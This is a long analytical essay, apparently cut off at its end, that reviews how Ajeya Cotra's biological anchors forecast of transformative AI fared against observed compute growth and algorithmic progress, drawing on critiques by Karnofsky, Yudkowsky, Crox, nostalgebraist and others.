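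The participants had an excuse, since ChatGPT did not yet exist and OpenAI had said almost nothing about GPT-4. But discussion made the experts' spending forecasts worse. They began with much higher figures than the superforecasters and lowered them after hearing the arguments. Participants also gave reasons for hardware prices to fall more slowly than Cotra expected, including physical limits, scarce materials and a shift of effort towards memory.

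Using the superforecasters' inputs in Cotra's model moves its median from about 2050 to about 2090. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* puts the resulting chance that developers can afford enough compute by 2030 at 3%, compared with Cotra's 8%. The tournament's forecasts were collected more carefully than Cotra's rough guesses, but using them would have moved the model further from what happened.

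The same superforecasters also directly estimated the probability of transformative AI by 2070. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, their median answer in a survey at the end of the tournament was 3.75%, while the model gives about 35% with their inputs. They must therefore have rejected a part of the model that the inputs don't cover, either Cotra's compute requirement or the idea that enough compute brings transformative AI at all. Better data on chips and budgets would not have changed their minds about either.

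### Why a study of image classifiers misled

Cotra's main source for algorithmic progress was Hernandez and Brown's measurements on image classifiers, which work out to 1.7-fold a year. Alexander compares the rate in Cotra's model, about 1.3-fold a year, with 3.0-fold a year for the AI systems that mattered.

Growth rates multiply, so taking logarithms splits the error into parts that add. About two thirds of the logarithm of $3.0/1.3$ comes from the study's rate of 1.7 being lower than 3.0. The other third comes from Cotra's decision to lower the study's rate to 1.3, when an upward adjustment would have been more accurate.

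Hernandez and Brown's study used an old and easy target. Image classifiers had long since passed AlexNet's accuracy by 2019, so most of the easy improvements at that level had already been made. Alexander cites later research in which the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varies by an order of magnitude between easy tasks and hard ones, and frontier AI is a hard one. Hernandez and Brown also found faster gains for some language and game-playing systems. Their figure was low even for image classifiers, since a 2022 study by Erdil and Besiroglu found the compute requirement halving every nine months, or falling 2.5-fold a year. The other survey Cotra knew of, by Katja Grace in 2013, covered six fields, mostly outside machine learning, and implied halving times of 13 to 36 months. Both of her sources implied slow progress, but neither measured what she wanted to forecast.

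Algorithmic progress in training language models is now usually estimated at about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three similar estimates. Epoch AI finds that the compute needed halves every eight months (2.8-fold a year), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei guesses about fourfold, and a study of the falling price of AI performance gives about threefold. The usual estimate is less solid than this agreement suggests. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, points out that the standard figure rests on data from 2012 to 2023 and covers only the main phase of training. It measures how much compute later developers needed to match a given model between 2023 and 2025, includes the training that follows the main phase, and estimates progress at 16-fold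 to 60-fold a year.

One critic objected that two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, drive that result. Their developers had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so others could easily match them with much less. Without those two, the critic expected the method to give roughly the older figure. The dispute is partly about which question to ask, because the compute needed to catch up with an inefficient model can fall very quickly while the compute needed to advance the frontier falls slowly. The answer also depends on the subject tested. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record on mathematics benchmarks but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering, so efficiency measured on one kind of test would not match efficiency measured on the other.

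Cotra's model used single values for hardware and algorithmic progress, so it could not express this kind of doubt. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued that it should have used distributions. With two more years of data than Cotra had, he also guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed. Her alternative settings let readers vary the rates, but her main estimate treated a number she called a matter of judgement as if it were known. That estimate gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those Alexander now considers typical.

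### Cotra's update of 2022

In August 2022, before most of these measurements, Cotra raised her overall estimate of the probability of transformative AI by 2036 to 35%, from 15% in 2020. Her new estimates for other years were 15% by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. The odds for 2036 rose from 0.18 to 0.54, so everything she had learned since 2020 amounted to a Bayes factor of about three.

Most of her reasons for revising the forecast after two years were not responses to new evidence. The table sorts the reasons by kind and lists those for earlier dates in her order, which is roughly by importance.

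| Reason | Kind of change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research is enough to count as transformative | Definition | Earlier |
| A first transformative model need not learn new skills as efficiently as people do | Judgement, following from the new definition | Earlier |
| More weight on simply scaling up language models | Judgement | Earlier |
| Investment and AI's own help will speed up research | Judgement about structure | Earlier |
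| Deep learning continued to improve with scale | New data | Slightly earlier |
| Some benchmarks advanced faster than forecasters expected | New data | Earlier, by an uncertain amount |
| Corrected FLOP per dollar for 2020 | Corrected data | Earlier |
| Larger networks need more training data than she had assumed | New data | Later |
| Companies had been slower than she expected to sell products built on language models | New data | Later |

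The first change on the list shortened the forecast the most. In 2020 Cotra had imagined a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker can, above all scientific research. By 2022 she thought it enough for AI to automate most of machine-learning research and engineering, because a much faster AI field would soon produce the more capable system. If human researchers would need ten years to get from that point to an AI scientist, AI developers who sped the field up tenfold would need one. The argument may be right, but it means the 2022 forecast is for an earlier event than the 2020 forecast, so the date would have moved part of the way from 2050 to 2040 even if nothing had happened in the world.

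The new definition also weakened the case for long training tasks, which had rested on the need to learn new skills efficiently. By 2022 Cotra saw little evidence that developers could train this ability more easily, but she now thought an AI programmer could speed up research without it, since code gives quick feedback and programmers have published enormous amounts of it. She had changed her mind about what the first model needed to do, but nothing she had observed favoured the short-task anchor over the long one.

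Readers noticed that Cotra's new numbers implied a drop in the yearly chance of transformative AI after 2040. If it had not arrived by 2036, the chance that it would arrive in the next four years was $(0.50-0.35)/0.65$, or 23%. If it had not arrived by 2040, the chance that it would arrive in the next ten years was only 20%. Cotra defended the drop, arguing that the boom in spending raised the yearly chance while it lasted, and that it could not last once companies were spending tens of billions on training. Critics replied that she could hardly know the slowdown would come around 2040, and that uncertainty about the year should make the drop more gradual.

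### Chinchilla and the amount of training data

One of the findings that pushed Cotra's date later came from DeepMind in 2022. A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large network on a little text or a smaller one on more, because the training compute of a language model is roughly

$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D,$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens, the word fragments it trains on. Research from 2020 had suggested that as budgets grow, most of the increase should go into a larger network. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained hundreds of models of different sizes and concluded that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion, with roughly 20 tokens for each parameter. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model of 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat DeepMind's own Gopher, which had four times as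 many parameters and had taken a similar amount of compute but less than a quarter of the data.

Cotra had taken the exponent in her own data formula, $\alpha \approx 0.8$, largely from the 2020 research. Chinchilla implies $\alpha = 1$. If both versions agree at the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, then at Cotra's brain-sized $3 \times 10^{14}$ parameters the new exponent raises the data requirement by

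$$\left(\frac{3\times10^{14}}{1.75\times10^{11}}\right)^{0.2} \approx 4.4.$$

That is about two thirds of an order of magnitude, or a little over a year's delay at growth of 3.6-fold a year.

Chinchilla showed how to train models more efficiently, yet it moved the date later in Cotra's model because she fixed the size of the network from the brain and then estimated how much data a network of that size needs. Chinchilla raised that estimate. Some readers found the later date puzzling, since developers could always ignore the discovery and train as before. A forecaster who instead fixed a level of performance would find that developers could now reach it with less compute, and would move the date earlier. Cotra's model had no obvious place for this gain except as algorithmic progress, which she entered separately and at a low rate.

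Chinchilla also casts some doubt on brain size as a guide to how large a network human-level AI needs. People can't double the experience they learn from without living twice as long, so evolution may have given them larger brains than they would need with unlimited data. An AI developer who can easily add text might then match a human with a much smaller network. Another reader disagreed, arguing that the product of size and training time is what counts, and that a larger network that learns faster from scarce data is more intelligent in the sense that matters for human-level AI, though neither side had a direct test.

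After Chinchilla, developers trained on more data per parameter, and eventually on far more than its optimum of 20 tokens. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. In 2024 Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15 trillion, nearly 40 per parameter, and used a similar amount of text for a model of only 8 billion parameters. The optimum minimizes only the cost of training, and a company that serves millions of users saves money by training a smaller model for longer because it is cheaper to run. In 2022, one estimate of the text publicly available for training raised a worry about supply, since it came to 3.2 trillion tokens and the median model in Cotra's report needed about 22 trillion data points. Developers passed the supposed limit within two years. Nobody has yet tested whether the proportional rule holds for a network a thousand times larger than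 GPT-3, the size at which Cotra needed it to hold.

### Davidson's extension and Crox's rerun

Tom Davidson's 2023 model kept Cotra's method for estimating the compute requirement, as *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) notes, and added the effect of AI on its own development. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson measures progress by the share of mental work, weighted by its economic value in 2022, that AI could readily automate. His central quantity is the gap in effective compute between AI that can do 20% of this work and AI that can do all of it, which he put at four orders of magnitude. AI that does part of the work speeds up research on chips and algorithms, and its earnings attract more investment, so the later part of the gap closes faster. In the full report, published by Open Philanthropy, the median simulation crosses the gap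 in three years. Alexander reports that these additions moved the median date from 2053 to 2043.

In 2025 Crox reran Davidson's model with observed inputs. According to Alexander, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. That is about the product of 3.6-fold growth in physical compute and 3.0-fold algorithmic progress. With Epoch AI's numbers, he says, Davidson's model gives human-level AI in 2030.

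His account uses the number 3.6 twice, for the growth forecasters expected in *effective* compute and for the growth Epoch AI observed in *physical* compute. This may be a coincidence, since Cotra's figures imply that effective compute would grow about 3.5-fold a year before 2025, with spending nearly doubling each year, chips improving 1.32-fold and algorithms 1.41-fold. The number is wrong for Davidson. Crox put the yearly growth in effective compute at about 2.5-fold in Davidson's original model and about 12-fold in the observed data, the latter because he took physical compute to be growing four- to fivefold a year.

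The choice of baseline changes how much of the blame falls on algorithms. On Alexander's numbers, algorithmic progress explains

$$\frac{\ln(3.0/1.3)}{\ln(10.7/3.6)} \approx 0.77$$

of the error in the logarithm of growth, or about three quarters. On Crox's numbers for Davidson's model, with 12 and 2.5 in the denominator, it explains a little over half, and the rest of the error lies in physical compute. Algorithmic progress is the largest single error either way.

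A more serious problem is that Epoch AI's growth rates alone do not give 2030. They moved Crox's starting point, Davidson's date of about 2040, to late 2034. Crox also lowered the compute requirement. From benchmarks and surveys, he judged that AI of late 2024 could do between 1% and 10% of AI research tasks, and he took 2.5% as his central estimate. He put those systems at about $10^{27}$ FLOP of effective compute (counted with 2022 algorithms) and extrapolated along Davidson's gap to full automation, which cut the requirement from $10^{36}$ to $2 \times 10^{32}$ FLOP. That change alone gives 2032, and the two together give late 2028. Crox's 2030 is an average over scenarios that run from 2026 to 2035.

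Only about half of the shift comes from replacing forecasts with measurements. The other half depends on a judgement about what fraction of research AI could automate in 2024, which nobody had measured and which Crox himself called highly uncertain. If the right figure was 0.25%, the requirement would be much higher and the date later. The 2030 result is therefore partly what the model would have given with better inputs, as Alexander presents it, and partly a new estimate of the one input that nobody can observe before the milestone. The agreement between 2030 and current expert opinion does not confirm the rerun either, because around the year 2000 Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg had also forecast the late 2020s, using little more than the number of operations a brain performs per second.

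### The twelve-order example at the observed rate

Cotra's structure can be tested more cleanly by leaving the requirement alone and changing only the growth rate. The date formula applied to a gap of 12 orders of magnitude gave a wait of about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth. At 10.7-fold,

$$t = \frac{12}{\log_{10} 10.7} = \frac{12}{1.03} \approx 11.7 \text{ years},$$

which puts the date around 2032. Changing one component at a time shows where those ten years come from.

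| Growth in physical compute | Algorithmic progress | Combined growth a year | Wait from 2020 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As forecast (2.8-fold) | As forecast (1.3-fold) | 3.6-fold | 22 years | 2042 |
| As observed (3.6-fold) | As forecast (1.3-fold) | 4.7-fold | 18 years | 2038 |
| As forecast (2.8-fold) | As observed (3.0-fold) | 8.3-fold | 13 years | 2033 |
| As observed (3.6-fold) | As observed (3.0-fold) | 10.7-fold | 12 years | 2032 |

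Correcting only the estimate of algorithmic progress produces nearly the whole shift, which supports Alexander's remark that one better number would have brought Cotra close to current forecasts. The projected level of compute is also roughly right. Growth of 10.7-fold a year from $10^{23}$ FLOP in 2020 gives about $10^{28}$ by 2025, and Crox's $10^{27}$ for late 2024 becomes about $10^{28}$ when counted with 2020 algorithms.

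Epoch AI's author, however, considers algorithmic progress of anywhere from twofold to fiftyfold a year plausible, with tenfold at the centre. If physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year, developers reach the target in 2034 at the twofold rate, in 2028 at tenfold and in 2025 at fiftyfold. They did not build a transformative model in 2025, so either progress of that kind doesn't carry over to such a model or the requirement is well above $10^{35}$. Cotra designed the formula for frontier models, so estimates of rapid catch-up can't simply go into it.

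Constant growth until 2032 would also run into physical limits. By then the largest run would use about $3 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP of physical compute, and Crox expects energy supply to constrain training at around $10^{29}$. He also expects data centres to cost hundreds of billions of dollars by about 2030 if the current pace continues. If growth fell in 2028 to about 5.6-fold a year, his central assumption for the early 2030s, the example would reach its target only about a year later, in 2033, because most of the required growth would have happened before the slowdown.

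One commenter on Alexander's essay suggested that Cotra's answer was partly due to social pressure, and that if she had entered a higher rate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else to keep a respectable date. As evidence, he noted that her 2022 update moved the date earlier for several reasons, but faster algorithmic progress was not one of them. Alexander replied that she'd had almost no other study to use and that most of her other inputs were accurate. His reply is persuasive about algorithmic progress. But the compute requirement depended heavily on judgement, and rerunning the model with observed inputs assumes that the forecaster would have left the other inputs unchanged.

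### Reasoning models and compute spent on answering

Cotra's model counts only the compute used in training. Since late 2024, developers have sold reasoning models, which learn by trial and error to work through a problem at length before answering, and which do better when they use more compute on each answer. None of her four inputs covers this test-time compute, so the model's structure may have failed as well as its numbers.

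Alexander thinks the omission is small. He counts two changes of trend in the history of AI. The first came around 2010, when training runs began to grow faster, and Cotra had taken it into account. The second came around 2024 and appears in METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. He doesn't consider it the new paradigm that Eliezer Yudkowsky had expected to make the calculation obsolete, and he thinks it is probably too small to show on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude.

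A commenter on LessWrong calls this exactly the sort of change that Yudkowsky had in mind. Each new GPT model up to GPT-4 had used about a hundred times the training compute of the one before, but the commenter estimates that GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much as GPT-4. Progress still continued quickly, and the commenter attributes much of it to test-time compute. Companies used to be able to use extra computing power only by building a larger model, which was also more expensive to run. Now they can also run the same model for longer on each problem, so the relation between training compute and ability, on which Cotra's whole method relies, is no longer a single curve.

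Another reader defended Cotra. He accepted that test-time compute had delivered about two years of progress almost for free, but argued that the gain would not last. Long answers soon cost more than hiring a person, he said, and the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models is between a thousand and a million times less efficient than ordinary training.

On Alexander's scale, where effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, two years of progress equals about two orders of magnitude. Between 2020 and 2025, observed growth exceeded expected growth by a total of $5 \times (1.03 - 0.56)$, or about 2.4 orders of magnitude, so by this estimate test-time compute was worth nearly as much as the whole error in the growth rate.

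The gain from reasoning models still can't be the cause of that error. The threefold rate of algorithmic progress comes from data that end in 2023, before anyone sold a reasoning model, and physical compute was also outrunning the forecast by then. Alexander is right about why Cotra's date was late, but the LessWrong reply is also right that her model lacks an input. Adding it would make a rerun's date earlier than 2032 if the gain carries over to a transformative model. How much earlier depends on whether the gain was a single step or the start of a trend. A single step fits into the old model as a one-time multiplier, like the one Cotra had already used for specialised chips. If the amount of useful thinking per answer keeps growing for years at a price that customers will pay, forecasters will need a second trend for the compute spent on answers, with its own budget and limits.

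## Which claims of the biological anchors model survive wrong inputs

Cotra's median of about 2050 is no longer a useful guide, but some readers never relied on it. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, where Cotra worked, used the model to set rough limits in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021). He asked by which dates he would be surprised not to see transformative AI, and which probabilities he would find hard to defend. Limits like these can hold despite wrong inputs if the errors are small compared with the margin left for them, or if they go in a direction that doesn't affect the limits.

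### Karnofsky's bounds

Karnofsky contrasted Cotra's model with climate models, which, as he understood them, estimate every major factor that could affect temperature and combine the estimates. Her model leaves out factors that anyone could identify in 2021 and would almost certainly matter. It assumes that transformative AI will come from one enormous training run on very hard tasks, but Karnofsky thought it more likely that companies would sell narrow systems, use the revenue and data to broaden them, and end up with some combination that could automate enough of science. The model also treats compute as the only major obstacle, although developers must find a way to give an AI a huge number of tries at the key task, which may be prohibitively difficult.

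The model can still set a rough upper limit on the date of transformative AI. Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) quotes Cotra's argument that by the time a developer can afford her brute-force route, somebody will plausibly have taken it or a cheaper one. Karnofsky calls this a soft upper bound because the brute-force route might fail however much compute a developer has.

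| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Lowest he found defensible | Highest he found defensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% | 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 2100 | Two in three | One in three | 90% |

His figure for 2060 rests mainly on the model's projection that developers could by then afford almost any training run he could imagine them needing, even one that trained a network ten times the size of a brain on very long tasks. They would also have had 40 years to improve their algorithms and collect data. He said he would be "at least mildly surprised" if transformative AI had not arrived by then. On most subjects he would put that level of confidence at 60% to 65%, but he lowered it to 50% because he thought such a claim carried a burden of proof.

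In the model, developers can afford by 2100 as many computations as all animals in history have performed. Eighty years is also longer than programmable digital computers had existed in 2021, and it was about as far ahead as he could describe a plausible future.

He saw concrete scenarios in which there would be enough compute by 2036, and he thought the model understated the chance that profitable products would attract investment and speed up progress. But there would not be enough compute if training requires long tasks. Fifteen years might also be too short to assemble the right training data, and every argument he had heard for 2036 depended on several uncertain things going right.

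Karnofsky based the ranges partly on the model, but they are his own judgements. The model gives a 78% probability by 2100, higher than his two in three. His median was 40 years away, and he knew people who had used the same analysis and reached estimates of 15 years or less.

### How far an error moves the date

The date formula gives the wait as $t = G/r$, where $G$ is the gap in orders of magnitude and $r$ is the yearly gain. An error of one order of magnitude in the required compute therefore changes the wait by $1/r$ years. This is 1.8 years at 3.6-fold annual growth, as given earlier, but about one year at the observed 10.7-fold.

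An error in the growth rate multiplies the whole wait. If the true rate is $r'$ instead of $r$, the new wait is $t' = t\,(r/r')$. The observed rate was 1.85 times the forecast rate, which cuts every wait to 54% of its forecast length. The lifetime anchor's median comes four years sooner, the evolution anchor's 15 years sooner, and the example with a gap of 12 orders of magnitude ten years sooner. Cotra spent most of her time on the requirement, but she would have had to overestimate it about 300,000-fold for that error alone to move the same example by ten years.

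Forecasters made this kind of argument before Cotra, and their forecasts were still wrong. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, stages a dialogue with imaginary versions of earlier forecasters, including the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose 1988 book projected AI on a par with people around 2010. The imaginary Moravec remarks that two tenfold errors in the same direction would shift his date by only about seven years. The real Moravec was nearly right about hardware, since supercomputers reached the ten trillion operations per second he expected in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. Large errors cause small shifts only when they are in quantities the formula includes, and Moravec's formula did not include the thing he lacked, a way to turn computing power into intelligence.

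### Room for error at each date

The table gives the average yearly growth in effective compute needed to get from $10^{23}$ FLOP in 2020 to the medians of four anchors by Karnofsky's three dates.

| Anchor | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks ($10^{31}$ FLOP) | 3.2-fold | 1.6-fold | 1.3-fold |
| Medium tasks ($3 \times 10^{34}$) | 5.2-fold | 1.9-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Long tasks ($10^{38}$) | 8.7-fold | 2.4-fold | 1.5-fold |
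| Evolution ($10^{41}$) | 13-fold | 2.8-fold | 1.7-fold |

Cotra expected growth of about 2.6-fold a year after 2025. At 1.9-fold, the medium-task anchor is still affordable by 2060, and at 1.7-fold even the evolution anchor is affordable by 2100. The result for 2036 varies within the range of growth rates that people were seriously considering. At 3.6-fold a year, developers reach only the short-task anchor by then, while at 10.7-fold they also reach the long-task anchor. No claim about 2036 that depends on the model is robust to an error of that size.

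The direction of an error matters as well as its size. "At least one in three by 2100" fails if progress is slower than the model assumed, but not if it is faster, whereas "at most 50% by 2036" fails if progress is faster. Each of Karnofsky's ranges runs from a lowest to a highest defensible probability. Cotra's errors mostly made her dates too late, so they cast doubt only on the highest probabilities.

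### Limits on money, power and chips

The averages in the table assume that growth lasts for decades, but at the observed rates it would reach two limits in about five years. GPT-4.5 cost about \$400 million to train. If the cost of the largest run keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, it will reach Cotra's spending ceiling of 1% of the US economy, roughly \$200 billion, in 2031. Physical compute growing 3.6-fold a year will pass $10^{29}$ FLOP at about the same time, and Crox expects energy supply to constrain training at around that level. Epoch AI estimates that total capital expenditure on AI is already close to \$1 trillion a year.

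Chip supply shows no sign of a limit yet. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the total compute of the TPUs (Google's AI processors) shipped by Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of two million Nvidia H100s. But one quarter of growth at one supplier is weak evidence about chip supply in the 2030s.

A slowdown in 2031 would delay the model's dates considerably without overturning the claim about 2060. If the observed rates hold until 2031, and spending then grows with the economy at 3% a year while chips improve 1.35-fold a year, physical compute would grow only about 1.4-fold a year from then on. If Cotra was also right to limit the algorithmic gain for the medium-task anchor to a factor of 1,000, that anchor needs $3 \times 10^{31}$ FLOP of physical compute. Developers would reach that in about 2048, and the long-task anchor's requirement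 in about 2065. Four of the model's six anchors would still be affordable well before 2060, but the description of developers "swimming in compute" by that date would no longer be accurate.

That limit on algorithmic gains is close to being tested. Algorithms that improve threefold a year improve a thousandfold in a little over six years. If that rate has held since 2020, language models have already reached the limit, and a few more years of progress would show that Cotra set it too low.

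The claims about 2100 depend more on hardware than Karnofsky suggested. He listed the claim that "extreme milestones" will become affordable this century among those that needed fewer of the model's assumptions. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* replies that the milestones become affordable mainly because Cotra assumed that chip prices would fall faster than they had in the previous decade. It adds that under her conservative settings, evolution-scale runs are still far from affordable in 2100. A rough calculation supports the reply. If hardware improves a millionfold from $10^{17}$ FLOP per dollar, spending 1% of an economy ten times larger than that of 2020 buys about $2 \times 10^{35}$ FLOP. The evolution anchor still needs $10^{36}$ after its full allowance of algorithmic progress. Even Cotra's main settings put such a run at the edge of what developers could afford.

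In the discussion below that comment, a reader from the chip industry gave a reason to doubt that the hardware trend could last so long. The cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy doubles about every 25. A leading factory cost \$17 billion in 2020. If both trends continued, one would cost 1% of annual world output in the late 2040s and all of it by about 2080. Another reader answered that each new factory also makes far more chips, so the cost per chip has stayed about the same. That is true so far, but the first reader pointed out that a factory built for a fiftieth of the cost would produce much less than a fiftieth as many chips.

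### Errors that push the same way

Independent errors partly cancel. If five inputs are each wrong by a factor of two in random directions, their product is typically wrong by a factor of $2^{\sqrt{5}}$, or about 4.7, compared with 32 if all five are wrong in the same direction. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander attributes Cotra's late date to the error in algorithmic progress and a few smaller errors that all went the same way.

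Two of Cotra's errors, however, made her date too early. Her budget for the largest training run of 2025 was 2.5 times too high, and she underestimated how much data a brain-sized network would need by a factor of about 4.4. Both were small compared with her underestimate of effective compute, which by 2025 had outgrown her forecast by more than two orders of magnitude.

Forecasting errors often go in the same direction because one attitude causes several of them. The modellers who forecast solar power made a series of assumptions that each looked cautious, and together they made the forecast price of solar too high. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report* applies similar caution to several inputs. It argues that hardware will improve more slowly than Cotra assumed, and that forecasters should be similarly conservative about inputs that depend on hardware, possibly including algorithmic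 progress. Chip prices fell at roughly the rate she had forecast, or a little slower on one measure. Algorithms improved far faster than she had forecast, so the same caution about algorithmic progress would have made that forecast worse.

### "The trick that never works"

Yudkowsky objected to the method itself. He argued that the arrival date of human-level AI depends on three things: how much compute is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much compute AI requires at each level of knowledge. Only the first can be read from a graph, and ignorance of either of the others makes the predicted date unreliable. In his view, biology cannot fill this gap, because an artificial system does not use computation the way a brain does, and its use is even less like evolution's. He compared the method to forecasting the power consumption of the first generally intelligent computer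 from the 20 watts a brain uses. Wide error bars and several alternative estimates do not help, on this view, if every estimate is of the wrong quantity.

He also cited Platt's law, the writer Charles Platt's observation that forecasters put human-level AI thirty years ahead no matter when they write. Cotra's 2020 median of 2050 fits that pattern. Karnofsky replied that past forecasts fit the law only loosely, and that if AI was now a few decades away or less, "a few decades" had been a good answer for the last few decades. He thought Moravec's forecast was impressive compared with the common intuition that human-level AI was nowhere near.

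Events since then have counted against Platt's law, at least for forecasts descended from Cotra's. Her median was 30 years away in 2020 and 18 years away in 2022, and Crox's 2025 rerun put it about five years away, a fall of about 25 years in five years. Yudkowsky had predicted that two years before the end of the world somebody would publish another biologically inspired estimate of thirty years, which could still happen.

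Yudkowsky and Karnofsky also disagreed about whether the model sets an upper bound at all. Yudkowsky denied it, because a bound requires that the brute-force route would work. He suspected that a network with GPT-3's design, enlarged to the size of a brain and trained by the methods of the day, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought that something fairly close to that design was a strong contender. Yudkowsky's own dialogue shows a problem with his position. If the route might fail, Cotra's dates could be too early, so he could not also call them predictably too late. He conceded this and concluded that the biological estimate gives almost no information about dates. On separate grounds, he expected AI sooner than Cotra did.

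Events so far partly support both Karnofsky and Yudkowsky. Alexander finds that larger training runs have mostly kept producing better models on schedule and that no new paradigm has replaced deep learning, which favours Karnofsky, although developers have changed how they train models since 2021. Yudkowsky said that the builders of human-level AI would not train networks of 300 trillion parameters, and so far nobody is known to have come close. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is over 700 times smaller. Karnofsky expected AI models of a size comparable to the brain within a decade or so. If he meant parameters, they would have to grow about 2.5-fold every year from 2024 to 2031, whereas they grew 2.3-fold in total between GPT-3 and Llama. Developers have found cheaper ways to improve models, which is consistent with treating Cotra's estimate as an upper bound, but it also means that nobody is building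 the kind of network her calculation describes.

Yudkowsky also tested the assumption that the compute needed for a given result halves every two to three years. If it does, he argued, researchers with the methods of 2006 and about fifty times the compute used in 2021 should have been able to reproduce any result of 2021. He thought this absurd, since in 2006 nobody could train networks of more than a few layers, and took it to show that a smooth multiplier cannot represent new ideas. But if the compute needed falls threefold a year, the factor over fifteen years is 14 million, so the absurd result may have come largely from Cotra's low rate, which turned out to be the model's most inaccurate input.

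### The charge that the model restates Moore's law

The blogger nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's model was little more than the assumption that Moore's law would continue, since with enough cheap compute almost any method works eventually. He varied the hardware input to show how much the forecast depended on it. With no further fall in the price of compute, the model gave a 34% chance of transformative AI by 2100. With an 864-fold improvement it gave 52%, and with Cotra's own assumption 78%. Another critic thought the 34% already included a 144-fold improvement, so that a sixfold gain had added 18 points, and called the output nonsense. In fact the two cases differed by the full 864-fold, nearly three orders of magnitude, so each order added about six points. The four further orders in Cotra's assumption added 26 points, which is a similar rate, as expected from a model that spreads its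 probability over twenty orders of magnitude.

The criticism is about half right for 2100. Hardware accounts for 44 of the model's 78 percentage points, and without it the model gives 34%, barely above the one in three that Karnofsky treated as the lowest defensible figure.

The charge that the forecast depends on continued chip progress is wrong for early dates. If chips improved 1.35-fold a year, they account for only about an eighth of the observed growth in effective compute, measured in logarithms. If chip prices had not fallen since 2020 and everything else were unchanged, the wait in the example of twelve orders of magnitude would be 13.3 years instead of 11.7. Alexander calls continued chip progress one background assumption among many, like the absence of a meteor strike. That understates nostalgebraist's wider point, which Alexander accepts, that an elaborate model can depend on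 one or two loosely guessed numbers. Nostalgebraist briefly mentioned algorithmic progress as another such number.

### Fixed inputs and the missing early dates

Hobbhahn complained that using single values for the growth rates made the distribution too narrow. A small example shows how this understates the chance of early dates. Suppose the compute requirement is equally likely to lie anywhere between 4 and 20 orders of magnitude above what developers could afford in 2020. One forecaster is certain that effective compute will grow 3.6-fold a year. Another gives equal chances to 3.6-fold growth, half that rate (1.9-fold) and twice that rate (13-fold), measured in orders of magnitude.

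| Forecaster | Affordable by 2030 | By 2040 | By 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain of 3.6-fold growth | 10% | 45% | 100% |
| Unsure of the pace | 18% | 51% | 82% |

In the example, uncertainty about growth nearly doubles the probability of AI by 2030 and lowers the probability by 2060 by 18 points. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report* made the same criticism as Hobbhahn and concluded that the corrected distribution should be wider and later. A reader replied that widening the distribution must also raise the chance of AI by 2030, as it does in the example.

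Cotra's spreadsheet and alternative sets of inputs let readers test her assumptions, yet her main estimate gave only a 10% chance by 2031, as Alexander's earlier essay *Biological Anchors* reports, and many forecasters now put their median at about that date. Cotra attached no probabilities to the sets of inputs, but this explains little of the gap. A reader could see that the aggressive set gave 45% by 2036 and still take her main estimate of 18% as the answer, but weighting the conservative, main and aggressive sets equally raises that figure only to 22%.

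The larger problem was that the values people thought worth trying covered too narrow a range. Hobbhahn's best-guess version of the model moved the median to 2036, partly by giving more weight to the anchors that need less compute. But it assumed algorithmic progress of only 1.5- to 1.7-fold a year, and his aggressive version assumed at most twofold. A formal analysis using his values would have shown that algorithmic progress was important, but its range would not have included the threefold rate.

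### Averaging anchors that may all be wrong

When Alexander published his retrospective in 2026, a critic on LessWrong revived Yudkowsky's objection in a new form. Averaging makes sense when several sound methods estimate the same thing with some noise, or when a forecaster is unsure which of several sensible possibilities is true, but it does not correct estimates produced by a faulty process. The critic illustrated this with an imaginary economist whose growth forecast averaged in the Second Coming at one end and generous aliens at the other, and a chancellor who defended the economist by saying that the extremes cancelled out. The critic took the evolution anchor as evidence that the process behind the biological anchors estimates was faulty, because more than 90% of the computation in that anchor belongs to nematodes, whose nervous systems have no evident bearing on how hard it is to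 build a mind.

Alexander defends Cotra by noting that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and that the estimate barely changes if only the medium-task anchor remains. He leaves open whether the anchors balance because of good design or luck.

His defence works for the median, but Karnofsky's claims are about the tails, where the extreme anchors matter most. In the earlier illustration of how the weights combine, the lifetime and short-task anchors supplied about three quarters of a 20% probability. A forecaster who kept only the medium-task anchor would give transformative AI almost no chance of arriving by the early date and near certainty of arriving by the end of the century. The 90% cap on the model's probability for 2100 comes from the weight on "none of these", which Cotra chose by judgement. So a forecaster can drop the extreme anchors without harm when estimating a central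 date, but has to defend them when giving bounds.

### The ranges in 2026

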